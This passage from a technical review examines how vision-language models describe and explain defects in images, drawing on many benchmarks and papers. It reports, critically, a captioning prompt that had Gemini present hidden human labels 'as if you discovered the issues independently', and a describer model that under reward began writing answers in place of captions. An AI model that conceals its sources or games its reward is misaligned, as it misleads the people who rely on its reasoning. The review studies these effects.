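2. The model that will later train on the caption looks at the image and answers each question ten times. Gemini compares the answers with the caption.
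3. If more than 20% of the answers to a question are wrong, Gemini edits that detail out of the caption.

In one example, "three limousines" becomes "vehicles" because the model couldn't count them or tell what they were.

Yanuka and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on original and edited captions. When LLaVA-7B was trained on human-written captions, the share of its claims that people judged false fell from 33.4% with the original captions to 17.1% with the edited ones. Its output also became much less informative, covering 31.8% of the details in the reference captions, down from 48.1%, and its average length fell from 109 words to 55. Results for the other two models went in the same direction, but the reduction in false claims could be small. PaliGemma's share fell only from 20.4% to 18.3%.

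When Yanuka and colleagues removed random details from the training captions, false claims fell from 47.2% to 34.7% by their automatic measure. Removing the details that the model couldn't see brought them down to 33.7%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from having less detail in the captions, whichever details were removed. This casts doubt on the idea that models hallucinate less because their training text contains only what they can see. Longer captions give a model more chances to be wrong, and the researchers found that errors become more common towards the end of a caption.

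KnowAda would also handle causes badly, because it checks whether the model's answer matches the caption, not whether the answer is visible in the image. Suppose engineers have traced all 1,000 rings to their true causes, and the model always answers "etching" when asked why a ring appeared. KnowAda would classify the cause as known in the 500 captions that name etching and remove it from the 500 that name deposition or wet processing. Etching would then be the only cause left in the edited captions. In practice, the model might never be tested on causes, since Gemini is instructed to write questions only about visible content. The guessed causes would then stay in the captions, because Gemini edits only the details that fail a question.

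### Captions written from hidden labels

Sometimes the caption writer has information that the trained model will lack, and may present it as something it saw. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Where, What, Why, and Importance* to build a dataset of 30,096 AI-generated pictures for training a model to find flaws, such as a hand with six fingers. People drew boxes around the flaws and wrote short notes. Gemini 3 Pro then received the boxes and notes as hidden context and wrote a detailed description of each flaw, along with the reasoning that supposedly led to it. Its prompt forbade any mention of the human labels and required it to behave "as if you discovered the issues independently".

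Gemini often couldn't have found the flaws on its own. When it drew boxes around flaws, their match with the human boxes scored 0.200 for visual flaws and 0.307 for mismatches with the text prompt that produced the picture, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second group of people scored 0.278 and 0.409. The reasoning in the training text therefore describes a search that Gemini didn't do and might well have failed at.

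Even so, the small model that trained on this text did better than Gemini, with scores of 0.255 and 0.376. It also invented fewer flaws. On pictures without visual flaws, Gemini correctly reported none 7.6% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the small model and 77.4% for people. Training on hidden labels therefore doesn't have to teach a model to invent. Here, the people who drew the boxes had looked at the same pictures, so the evidence was there for the small model to learn from.

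A further round of reinforcement learning improved the boxes slightly but lowered the 69.7% to 56.0%. The scoring may explain this. The part that grades the boxes deducted 0.8 points for missing every flaw in a picture but only 0.3 for reporting flaws in a clean one, so a model that was unsure would score better by reporting something.

The "why" in the paper's title refers to what looks wrong with a flaw, not what produced it. The same prompt would be much riskier if it asked for root causes. Suppose Gemini received "uneven etching" from a factory log, along with a map of an edge ring, and had to write as if it had inferred the cause from the map. It would have to invent visual evidence for a true cause, perhaps by writing that the ring's ragged inner border points to etching. A model trained on such text would learn to guess a cause and support it with a convincing observation. Gemini could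 avoid this by citing the log openly, provided the small model also received the log.

### From earlier scans to causes

None of the studies named here tested the effect of removing cause claims from training text. The X-ray experiments are the best substitute, but they differ from the wafer case in important ways. Comparisons with earlier scans use a small set of words, so a filter can find most of them. Cause claims are worded in more varied ways, and some are part of a defect's name, as with "scratch". But cause claims are easier to remove without losing the description. Deleting "caused by uneven etching" from a sentence about a ring leaves the description complete, whereas an editor can't rewrite "The heart size is unchanged" without the comparison, because the sentence doesn't include the heart's actual size.

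Xu and Lian could test this directly with little extra work, because they already have most of the text. They could train one copy of their small model on the full analyses, which mix causes with descriptions, and another on the spatial-only and root-cause texts under separate questions. Both copies would then describe the same new maps, and people would count the causes in their answers. If the arithmetic is right, the first copy will name causes about as often as Gemini did, and the second almost never. The test would also need maps with confirmed causes to show whether either copy is more often right when asked directly for the cause, and the public collections don't have such maps.

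## How well models explain causes from images

The public wafer maps lack confirmed causes, so the direct evidence comes from other images, such as microscope images of circuits, photographs of everyday scenes and videos of car crashes. The best models do well when the cause is visible in the image, but much worse on close-up images of chip defects, which usually show only the result.

### Causes of defects in chip images

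Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LDU-Bench*, ran the test that comes closest to our wafer maps. They used images that chip engineers take with an electron microscope to review lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto a wafer. Each image shows a small patch of circuitry in close-up, so it contains far more detail about a defect than a wafer map does. The models had four tasks:

- decide whether the image contains a defect (1,761 images)
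- name its morphology, choosing from 11 defect types and "normal" (the same images)
- draw a box around it (984 images)
- name its cause and give a short reason (532 images)

Each task starts afresh from the image, so a model that gets the morphology wrong can still get full marks for the cause.

Experts reviewed the correct cause for each of the 532 images. A program then compares the model's answer with theirs. It gives 1 for the same cause or a synonym, 0.5 for a different cause from the same broad group, and 0 for anything else. It also measures how well the keywords in the answer match a reference list, again from 0 to 1, and combines the two:

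score = 0.7 × cause match + 0.3 × keyword match

These are the results for six general-purpose models, all released in 2026. The last column is calculated from the formula. If GPT-5.4 had earned no points for keywords, its average cause match would be 0.409 ÷ 0.7, or 0.58, so it can't have named the experts' cause more than 58% of the time. The true share is probably lower, because some of its points must have come from keywords and related causes.

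| Model | Defect or not | Morphology | Location | Cause | Named the experts' cause, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.201 | 0.492 | 0.409 | 58% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.909 | 0.239 | 0.338 | 0.395 | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.856 | 0.249 | 0.269 | 0.376 | 54% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 0.884 | 0.408 | 0.353 | 0.297 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.876 | 0.266 | 0.254 | 0.255 | 36% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.504 | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 11% |

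The five commercial models are good at noticing that something is wrong but poor at every later step, including locating the defect and naming its cause. AnomalyGPT, an older model built to find defects, scored 0.384 on location, higher than four of them, but it can't name causes.

GPT-5.4 scores even lower on morphology than on causes. This doesn't show that it explains defects better than it identifies them, because the morphology task gives no partial credit and some of the difficulty lies in the labels, which differ from factory to factory. On pairs of easily confused defects, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.480 to 0.604 when the prompt included short definitions. People also find the labels hard. Annotators who relabeled 100 images without seeing the existing labels matched them on 79.

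### Accurate evidence for the wrong cause

Ji and colleagues also had people read 250 of the explanations that models gave for the causes they named. Nearly all the explanations cited relevant visible features, and only three (1.2%) contained a hallucination. Yet the best model's cause score on the same images was 0.216, so it named the experts' cause at most 31% of the time.

Both results can be true because the readers were checking the evidence and not the conclusion. Consider this explanation of our wafer map:

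> The failed chips form a closed ring at the edge, so the cause is uneven etching.

Everything in the first half of the sentence matches the map. If wet processing caused the ring, the explanation is wrong, but a reader looking for invented visual details would find none. Under Mickus and colleagues' broader definition of hallucination, which includes claims the image doesn't support, many more than three would probably count.

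This means that good visual evidence in an explanation is a poor sign that the stated cause is correct. It also gives some support to keeping observations and causes in separate texts, since the observations are usually worth keeping even when the causes aren't.

It's harder to tell why the models gave the wrong causes. They may have lacked information about chip-making, or the images may not have contained enough information for anyone to choose between the possible causes. One way to find out would be to have a second group of experts choose causes for the same images and measure how often they agree with the first. Ji and colleagues report such a check for morphology but not for causes. They also don't explain why the best score was so much lower on the 250 explanations than on the full set.

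The experts' causes may also be wrong. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they had no process logs or equipment records, which factories rarely release, and that they tested only whether models could match visible signs to the reviewed causes. If experts in a similar test labelled every edge ring "etching", a model that correctly identified a deposition fault would lose marks, and so would one that declined to name a cause.

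### When the cause is in the picture

*CCRV-Bench* (Gao, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests models on 100 photographs of everyday scenes in which people can see the cause. The questions include why an object is hanging, bent or standing still. Human reviewers removed any case that required an unsupported assumption or had several equally plausible explanations, a rule that would exclude our edge ring.

GPT-5.1 wrote the questions and graded each answer on whether it identified the right objects, then the right physical mechanism, then the right conclusion. An answer that failed one step got no credit for later steps. On the 200 questions about causes, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 91.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 88.2%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from 2025, scored lowest of the 14 models, at 47.3%.

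GPT-5.5 is only slightly newer than the GPT-5.4 that did so badly on chip defects, so the model version probably doesn't explain most of the difference. In the photographs, unlike the chip images, the causes are visible and the objects are ordinary ones that models have seen many times in training. Testing models on chip images with a visible cause, such as a stray particle lying across a circuit line, could separate these effects. High scores would suggest that the main problem is missing evidence, and low scores that it is missing knowledge.

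Gao and colleagues then made the questions harder in four ways, for example by replacing the names of objects with labels such as "Node_A". GPT-5.5's score on questions about causes fell to 78.6% and Gemini's to 60.9%. The change that lowered scores most required the answer to include the coordinates of the relevant object. Across all question types, it reduced Gemini's score from 89.8% to 37.6% and GPT-5.5's from 89.3% to 75.5%. Some models can therefore give a good explanation in ordinary circumstances but struggle to connect it to a particular part of the image.

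Another change added a false statement to the question, and every model scored higher than before, with an average of 90.2%. Gao and colleagues suggest that rejecting the statement may have directed the models' attention to the relevant evidence, though the questions and the grading also changed. The false statements all contradicted the photograph, but a wafer engineer is more likely to ask something like "Which tool should we check, given that etching caused this ring?" The wafer map doesn't contradict the assumption about etching, so being able to reject visibly false statements may not help.

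GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are among the newest models in these tests, but stronger ones have come out since. Newer models may well do better where the errors come from misreading the image or not knowing enough about chips, but they still can't tell apart two rings that look identical.

### Answers that don't need the image

A model can sometimes answer a question about an image without using the image. *MMAD* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of this in factory inspection, although the models it tested are now old. The test has 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 images of industrial products. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, scored 83.4% on questions about the consequences of a defect but 55.6% on questions about where the defect was. People without inspection experience scored 81.5% on consequences and 85.6% on location.

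GPT-4o's scores make more sense if it was relying on general knowledge than if it was working from the image, since it should then have needed to find the defect before it could judge the consequences. For example, a question about a cable with damaged insulation almost gives away that the answer involves a short circuit, and a model can infer that without finding the damage in the image.

Jiang and colleagues tested this by withholding the images from three versions of an open model, InternVL2. Here are the results for the largest version. The last column gives the share of the model's advantage over random guessing, which scores 25%, that remained without the image.

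| Question about the defect | With image | Without image | Advantage left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 80.5% | 70.4% | 82% |
| Appearance | 66.3% | 43.9% | 46% |
| Location | 56.7% | 28.5% | 11% |
| Type | 54.2% | 25.9% | 3% |

The smallest version's score on consequences hardly changed, falling from 78.1% to 75.3%. Without the image, a model can still use the wording of the question and rule out implausible options. That was enough to answer most questions about consequences, but it barely helped in naming the defect's type.

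These questions are about a defect's possible consequences, not its causes. Jiang and colleagues write that quality inspectors need to analyse causes, but none of their seven tasks requires a model to identify one. Causes and consequences are similar in that neither is usually visible and both are widely covered in general text. The multiple-choice format may also exaggerate the effect. *RobustMAD* (2026) criticises it for not reflecting the open-ended questions of real inspections, where a model has no options to rule out.

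The results on chip defects hint at the same problem. If models worked out causes from the morphology they saw, those better at naming morphology should also have been better at naming causes. Among the five commercial models, the order was nearly reversed. GPT-5.4 came last on morphology and first on causes, while GLM-5V-Turbo came first on morphology and fourth on causes. Five models are too few to prove much, and a model can recognise a shape without knowing the factory's name for it. But asking Ji and colleagues' cause questions without the images would easily show how much of the 0.409 depends on the images.

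### Fault and missing evidence in crash videos

A roadside camera can record a car running a red light, but not how much the driver had drunk. *CrashSight* (Gan, Ma et al., 2026) tests models on both kinds of information with about 13,000 multiple-choice questions on 250 crash videos. Some questions are about the main cause of the crash or the traffic violation. Others are traps about details that can't be determined from the video, such as whether the driver was on the phone, or about a vehicle that isn't there.

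They tested only small open models from 2024 and 2025, and fine-tuned two of them on questions about other crashes. The table gives the share of correct answers for three of the models, one fine-tuned version and a group of human experts.

| Model | Who was involved | Cause or violation | Trap questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 36.0% | 50.6% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 51.9% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
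| InternVL3 8B | 58.1% | 71.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, fine-tuned | 63.2% | 83.9% | 97.8% |
| Human experts | 94.7% | 94.5% | 99.2% |

All four models were better at naming the cause than at identifying the vehicles and people involved. Similarly, GPT-4o was better at consequences than at finding defects. The experts did about equally well on both. Gan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helped with causes partly because the same ones recur across the training examples. If so, some of the gain comes from learning which causes are common. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 87 questions about causes, so the gain from fine-tuning is about 15 more correct answers.

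The results on the trap questions are more hopeful. The smallest model chose invented answers more often than random guessing would. But after fine-tuning on examples whose correct answer was that the question can't be answered from the video, Qwen2.5-VL 7B got only four trap questions wrong. It also declined to answer no ordinary questions, down from seven before fine-tuning. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a model can learn when to answer "I don't know" if its training examples use that answer in the right places.

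However, multiple choice makes this easier than it would be in practice. The right answer was among the options, often in the same words, and a model could do well by picking "cannot be determined" whenever it appeared. An engineer who asks why a ring formed doesn't supply that option. A fairer test would ask the same questions without options and count how often the model invented an answer.

Gan and colleagues also had to correct much of the generated text they used to build their questions. A large open model first drafted a description of each crash, including its potential causes. Three trained annotators then checked the drafts for vague causes, misidentified vehicles, wrong positions and misplaced boundaries between the stages of the crash. Nearly 90% of the drafts needed substantial corrections for at least two of these problems. The corrected causes are still experts' judgments from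 the video, and Gan and colleagues warn against treating them as the legal truth about who was at fault.

### Symptoms and diagnoses in plants

Models may also describe images of plant diseases well but explain them badly. In *Thinking Like a Botanist*, Arman (2026) built a test from 24,950 plant images and found that leading models described symptoms adequately but struggled to diagnose the disease. Guiding a model through a series of structured questions made its diagnoses more accurate and reduced hallucination.

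*SAGE* (2026) attributes the difficulty to missing knowledge about how each disease looks on each crop. It offers a reference collection covering 335 crops, which a model can consult without further training. Every statement about a symptom in the collection comes with a quotation from a web page. If missing knowledge is the main problem, both this collection and larger models should help. We still couldn't determine the cause of our edge ring with either one.

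Plant images can also be ambiguous. *AgriChain Visually Grounded Expert Verified Reasoning for Interpretable Agricultural Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that symptoms vary with the plant's variety and age, and that stress from causes other than disease can produce similar symptoms. General-purpose models often misdiagnose leaves with too much confidence, according to the paper. Its own model, trained on expert-checked explanations that each had a confidence label, identified 73.1% of 1,000 test images correctly.

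Some plant tests include direct questions about causes, such as "What is the cause of the unhealthy appearance of this leaf?" in *PlantExpertVQA* (2025). The answer comes from a database entry for the disease, which lists the organism responsible. This works because the cause of a plant disease is largely known once the disease is identified, which isn't true in the same way of a pattern identified as "Edge-Ring".

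### Fluent answers and causal chains

The tests so far compare a model's cause with a reference answer. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* instead tests whether a model can lay out the steps of an explanation. Its questions are about imagined changes to ordinary photographs, such as what would happen to some beach umbrellas in a strong wind. In one version, the model just answers. In the other, it must first write a chain such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple". Two model judges score the answers and the chains from 0 to 10, and the "abstraction gap" is the relative difference:

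gap = (text score − chain score) ÷ text score

The researchers tested eight open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on 500 photographs. On the harder questions, CogVLM2 scored 8.11 for its ordinary answers and 1.37 for its chains, a relative gap of 0.83. Averaged over the two types of what-if question, the relative gap was at least 0.5 for seven of the eight models. The exception was LLaVA-NeXT, whose chains were nearly as good as its ordinary answers.

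The paper interprets a large gap as a sign that models can write fluent explanations without understanding causes. But many of the low scores came from models that didn't write a chain at all. CogVLM2 wrote only ordinary text in 81% of cases and nothing in another 17%. LLaVA-RLHF wrote nothing in 76% of cases. These scores don't show whether the models understand causes, because the models may simply have failed to follow an unfamiliar format.

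In further experiments, asking for a list separated by commas instead of arrows didn't help the weakest models, which suggests that the arrows weren't the problem. But asking for the answer before the chain reduced the gap for all four models tested. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the gap fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so that model could evidently write much better chains than its original score suggested.

The researchers also fine-tuned five of the models on 45,000 examples, which included chains for all the what-if questions. Qwen-VL-Chat's chain score on the harder questions rose from 4.28 to 6.47, but MiniGPT-4's fell from 2.05 to 0.54. A copy of MiniGPT-4 trained without any chains scored almost the same, 0.53. The paper concludes that fine-tuning can't create an ability a model lacks. That may be true, but a problem with the training or the prompt seems at least as likely to explain MiniGPT-4's low score,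 because a model should be able to imitate arrows between short phrases after thousands of examples, whether or not it understands them.

Newer models have less trouble with the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, scored 8.60 for text and 8.46 for chains, and Qwen3-VL scored 7.80 and 5.74. The gap between text and chain scores is therefore not permanent in vision-language models. Even a good chain wouldn't prove that a cause is correct. For example, "Uneven etching → damaged chips at the edge → ring of failures" is a good chain, but it would be wrong for half of our rings.

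Fine-tuning on thousands of examples of causal reasoning didn't make the models noticeably worse at reporting what was in a picture. They did about as well as before on two standard tests of whether models invent objects, and LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on one of them was 0.86 both before and after training. But the training answers described what would happen in imagined situations and didn't present guesses about the past as facts, so these results don't show whether training on such guesses would damage description.

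### Causes that nobody asked for

In all these tests, the question invites an inference. To measure how often models make one unprompted, we need questions about what is visible. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this with a test called RSHBench. It has 371 questions about satellite and aerial images, and models have to write out their reasoning before they answer. Three model judges then check the reasoning and the answer for statements that the image doesn't support, and label each type of error.

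The eight models they tested date from 2023 to 2025 and include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. Between 47% and 61% of their answers contained a hallucination. These are the rates for three types of faulty reasoning:

| Type of error | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Invalid reasoning, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow | 19–30% |
| Giving something a role or function that the image doesn't show | 9–18% |
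| Inferring a cause, intention or function without evidence | 0–3.8% |

The models rarely gave unjustified causes, but this may be partly because few of the questions called for a causal explanation. The highest rate was 3.8%, or 14 of 371 answers, and four of the models had only one such answer each. Most of the questions are about colours, shapes, numbers, positions and types of scene. Counting the ships in a harbour, for example, rarely involves explaining how they got there. If only 20 of the questions called for a cause, 14 errors would be a failure rate of 70% on those questions, although the table would still list 3.8%.

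The instructions also told the models "Do NOT speculate or guess" and not to mention functions or intentions unless these were directly observable. Even so, up to 18% of answers gave something a role or function that the image didn't show. Models might likewise suggest causes without being asked when they describe a wafer map, because much of what people write about edge rings explains what causes them.

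Some of the errors may begin with a misreading of the image. Liu and colleagues developed a method that makes a model zoom in on the relevant part of the image before it answers. The method cut the share of answers with a hallucination from 49.9% to 38.8% for GeoZero, a model built for satellite images. The number of answers with an unjustified cause fell from 14 to 8, but that change is too small to rely on. Zooming in on a wafer map would help a model describe the ring's width but not explain what caused it.

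On present evidence, models more often give a wrong cause when asked for one than volunteer an unjustified one. GPT-5.4 failed to name the experts' cause for at least 42% of the chip defects, and the other models did worse. In the satellite test, every model volunteered an unjustified cause in less than 4% of its answers. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and images, and the models in the satellite test had few opportunities to volunteer causes and clear instructions not to guess. A better test would be to ask models only to describe a large set of wafer maps, with no warning about speculation, and count the causes in their descriptions.

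The two failures also need different remedies. Separating the texts, as Xu and Lian did, mainly helps keep causes out of descriptions and does little to correct wrong answers to "Why did it happen?"

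## Whether one component should describe and another explain

Even with separate training texts, a single model still both describes and explains. Xu and Lian's small model receives the wafer map whether the question is about location or cause. A running system can separate the two tasks more strictly by having one component write a report of what is visible in the image and a second component, which never receives the image, infer the cause from that report.

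The main attraction of this design is that people can inspect the report. If the explanation mentions a gap in the ring and the report doesn't, the second component must have made up the gap, because it never saw the map. Anyone can see this by comparing the two texts. If a single model mentions a gap, someone has to look at the map to check whether it's there.

The main drawback is that the second component can't use anything the report omits. Suppose half of a plant's scratches are straight and come from transfer robots, and the other half are curved and come from polishing. A model that sees the map could name the right source every time. But if the report contains only "a thin scratch near the centre", the second component will be right at most half the time.

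The second component also inherits any errors. If the report describes a curved scratch as straight, even a perfect reasoner will blame the robot.

### From drone photo to maintenance report

Malikussaid and Gohar (2026), in *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation*, built a split system for inspecting wind-turbine blades. It has four steps:

1. A detector called YOLO26 draws a box around each defect in a drone photo. It labels the defect as coating damage, dirt, markings or missing teeth on a vortex generator (a strip of small fins that steadies the airflow), and adds a confidence score.
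2. A fixed rule turns each box into words. It finds the centre of the box and assigns it to a cell in a 3 × 3 grid. If *x* and *y* run from 0 to 1 across and down the photo, the column is 3*x* rounded down and the row is 3*y* rounded down, counting from 0. A box centred at *x* = 0.75 and *y* = 0.135 falls in column 2, row 0, which is the top right.
3. A search program uses the label to find the closest match among 42 maintenance procedures.
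4. Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, receives all of this as text and writes the maintenance report.

The language model learned the task from 947 reports written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which also worked from the boxes and labels without seeing the photos. A consultant checked 95 of these reports and rejected 17. If the unchecked reports were faulty at the same rate, about 150 faulty reports stayed in the training data. The paper gives the number of training images as 947 in one place and 325 in another.

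The finished report lists each defect's type, grid cell and coordinates, a severity code, an urgency flag and the relevant procedure. It has no field for the cause. The repair advice comes from the procedure, which the system picks by defect type alone. For missing teeth, the sample procedure is to replace the strip within 14 days and check the next 30 cm of blade for separating layers. A repair crew can do this without knowing why the teeth broke off, so the report can omit the cause, which mostly keeps the system from inventing one. But the report wouldn't help an engineer who wants to know why the teeth keep breaking.

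The generated data still contains some inferences. The detector doesn't rate severity, so the language model has to infer it from the defect's type and bounding box. The fixed rule also labels the top left of every photo "leading edge" and the top right "trailing edge", which is correct only if every photo shows the blade in the same orientation.

### What the error rates measure

Malikussaid and Gohar tested the system on 70 photos and added its parts one at a time.

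| System | Hallucination rate | Score from a model judge (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, working from the photo | 65% | 3.3 |
| Detector's labels without positions, general language model | 49% | 4.7 |
| Labels and positions, DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 5.9 |
| Labels and positions, small Qwen model before fine-tuning | 38% | 4.6 |
| Labels and positions, small Qwen model after fine-tuning | 18% | 7.4 |
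| The same with retrieved procedures | 4% | 8.6 |

In a separate test on 50 photos, including positions in the prompt reduced the share of location statements that contradicted human annotators' boxes from 58% to 14%. The remaining 14% casts doubt on Malikussaid and Gohar's claim that the language model can't invent a position that contradicts coordinates in its prompt. Some of those errors may come from the detector and others from the language model.

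The judge, GPT-4o, graded each report's factual accuracy by comparing the report with the detector's list of defects rather than with the blade itself. About 21% of the detector's boxes were false alarms, and it missed about one defect in eight. A report that repeated a false alarm would count as accurate.

The results also do not show that splitting the system caused the improvement. GPT-4V is a 2023 model with no special training for this task, while the split system has a trained detector and a fine-tuned language model. A fairer comparison would be with a vision-language model fine-tuned on the same photos and reports.

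### One model that finds and explains

In *OmniAD*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on an outside detector. A detector's output depends on a threshold that someone has to choose, and its mistakes pass directly to the model that writes the explanation. They also think that even when the detector points to the right place, it can distract the model from the rest of the object.

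The OmniAD model produces a single written response. It first lists, in a compact code, the cells of a 24 × 24 grid over the photo that look defective. It then reasons in words and answers the question. OmniAD therefore also reports the apparent defects before it explains them, but it still has access to the photo while it reasons.

The team started with Qwen2.5-VL and fine-tuned it on 6,400 question-answer pairs about 1,600 images. They then used reinforcement learning on 1,100 pairs about another 293 images, with a reward made up of three parts:

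- 1 point for following the required format
- on a defective image, up to 2 points for how well the listed cells match the true defect, and on a clean image, 1 point for listing none
- 1 point for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one

OmniAD averaged 79.9% on MMAD, the multiple-choice inspection test that covers consequences but not causes. OmniAD's starting model scored 64.0%, GPT-4o 74.9%, ordinary people 78.7% and experts 86.7%.

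The researchers tested the argument against outside detectors by marking defects on the photos and showing the marked photos to the original Qwen model. Some marks came from the detector AnomalyCLIP and others from the correct answers. The table gives the change in percentage points for four of the nine kinds of mark they tried.

| Mark on the photo | Average | Locating the defect | Consequences of the defect |
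|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's box | +0.8 | +6.6 | −2.5 |
| Detector's highlight | −4.4 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| Correct box | +8.2 | +26.2 | −1.1 |
| Correct mask | +3.6 | +5.7 | −2.4 |

The detector's marks helped the model locate defects but often made its other answers worse. Correct marks raised the average score, so the detector's errors seem to cause much of the harm. Even correct marks slightly lowered scores on questions about consequences, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to distraction. But Jiang and colleagues found that models can answer most of those questions without the image, so marks could add little there.

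The Qwen model still received the whole photo in this experiment, so the results show the effect of pointing at a defect. They don't test the turbine design, in which a written report replaces the image.

The tests of OmniAD's own parts are more informative. A version that neither listed cells nor reasoned in words averaged 68.0%. Listing cells alone raised this to 72.5%, reasoning in words alone to 77.4%, and both together to 79.1%. Most of the gain came from the written reasoning, and listing cells first to locate the defect added only 1.7 points. OmniAD's score shows that one model can do both jobs well, but not that joining them is better than splitting them, because the researchers didn't train a comparable model to work with an outside detector.

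Learning to explain may also make a model slightly worse at recognising defective images. Zhou, Rehm and colleagues (2026), in *GenAU*, built a single model that detects, outlines and names defects. When they added examples of reasoning to its training, its score for recognising defective images fell from 87.6 to 84.7 out of 100. But GPT-4o rated its answers about a defect's significance, likely cause and prevention at 6.43 out of 10, compared with 5.44 for the model they started from. These ratings don't measure how often the causes were right.

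### Direct answers compared with describing first

The best controlled comparisons come from general tests of visual reasoning. *Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024) used one model to describe an image and another to answer a question from the description. GPT-4o scored 61% when it did both jobs and 61.6% when it answered directly from the image. Smaller models often did better with an outside reasoner, because their own language models were weak.

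The reasoner's accuracy depended heavily on what the description contained. With GPT-3.5 as the reasoner and GPT-4o as the describer, 48.4% of answers were correct when the descriptions were general, and 54.5% when GPT-4o also received a hint about what to look for. On questions about fine detail, the hint raised accuracy from 41.6% to 51.6%. A describer that doesn't know the question can easily omit what the reasoner needs.

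*Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on physics and geometry problems. Each model answered from the diagram, from a caption it had written without seeing the question, or from a caption written by a person. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Physics: diagram | Physics: own caption | Physics: human caption | Geometry: diagram | Geometry: own caption | Geometry: human caption |
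|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.0% | 55.9% | 62.1% | 65.0% | 71.4% | 67.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.2% | 36.0% | 38.5% | 39.4% | 35.0% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 26.2% | 25.5% | 28.7% | 30.3% | 28.3% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 27.0% | 26.2% | 28.7% | 30.2% | 26.9% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18.0% | 18.8% | 22.2% | 32.8% | 28.4% | 52.2% |

Gemini did clearly better with its own captions, while the other models usually did slightly worse with theirs. Gemini's captions were also much better, with 21–63% fully correct depending on the test, compared with at most 28% for any other model. The other models' faulty captions lowered their scores surprisingly little, perhaps because these models misread the diagrams just as badly when they answered directly. Human captions improved their geometry scores by 7 to 21 points, so their main weakness in geometry was reading the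 diagram.

These captions weren't pure descriptions, because the models also had to explain the scientific principles involved. In wafer inspection, that would be like allowing the report to discuss etching.

*Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains, mostly from using a better reasoner. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 42.0% on seven tests when it answered directly. When it passed a caption and a tentative solution to Qwen3-8B, a stronger text-only model, the average rose to 47.5%, and further training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised it to 53.2%. When the trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B did the reasoning itself, describing the image first raised its score only from 44.7% to 46.1%, and it still had the image as input while it reasoned.

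Newer single models did better still. InternVL3.5-8B, which uses the same Qwen3-8B as its language model, averaged 60.3%, though it took more than 850 times as much computing power to train. In these tests, splitting improved an older model with relatively little computing power, but it was not the most accurate design.

Gou and colleagues rewarded the describer whenever the reasoner reached the right answer from its caption. The describer soon began to write solutions instead of captions, which matters if it is supposed to leave out causes, so they added a penalty for outputs that contained no caption. A stricter penalty for including any part of the solution lowered the average from 53.2% to 51.1%. They argue that a good description sometimes has to contain the answer, as when someone asks what time a clock shows.

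Unlike a clock's hands, which show the time, an edge ring doesn't show its cause. If a plant trained a describer this way on questions about causes, it would reward phrases such as "a ring typical of uneven etching" whenever etching was the expected answer. The description would then contain the guess that the split system was meant to keep out.

One compromise is to let the reasoner ask for more detail. *PRISM* (2026), a system for agents that act in visual environments, has its language model question a vision-language model instead of relying on a single description. In wafer inspection, the reasoner could ask whether a scratch is curved, and an engineer could review the question and answer. The reasoner would have to ask only about visible features, because the answer to "Does this look like etching?" would be another guess about the cause.

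### When a single model reasons at length

A single model has access to the image throughout its answer, but it may rely on the image less as the answer gets longer. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary Qwen2.5-VL models with eight models derived from them and trained to reason at length. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five tests of visual accuracy. They also gave less *attention* to the image, meaning the image had less weight in the calculation of each new word.

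The researchers then made the reasoning longer or shorter by adjusting the models' internal activity. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy usually rose at first and then fell. Questions about what was visible needed less reasoning than mathematical ones, but removing the reasoning altogether lowered accuracy on both. These were small models, and Liu and colleagues found that larger ones generally kept a better balance between reasoning and visual accuracy.

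*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern within single answers. Attention to the image peaked in the first few tens of tokens (words or parts of words) and then declined, while attention to the model's own earlier text kept growing. The model therefore starts to resemble a split system, with the opening of its answer serving as the report. This may not be a problem if the opening is accurate. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) found that reasoning without hallucinations almost always led to answers without them.

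The type of reasoning matters as well as its length. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (Ma, Suo and colleagues, 2026) divides a small model's reasoning into ordinary steps and associative ones, which relied more on the model's own associations than on the image. GPT-5 proposed the labels, and three annotators checked them. The associative steps contained hallucinations about five times as often as the ordinary ones. When the model wrote its answer, less than 4% of its attention went to the image, so it could easily repeat hallucinations from its reasoning.

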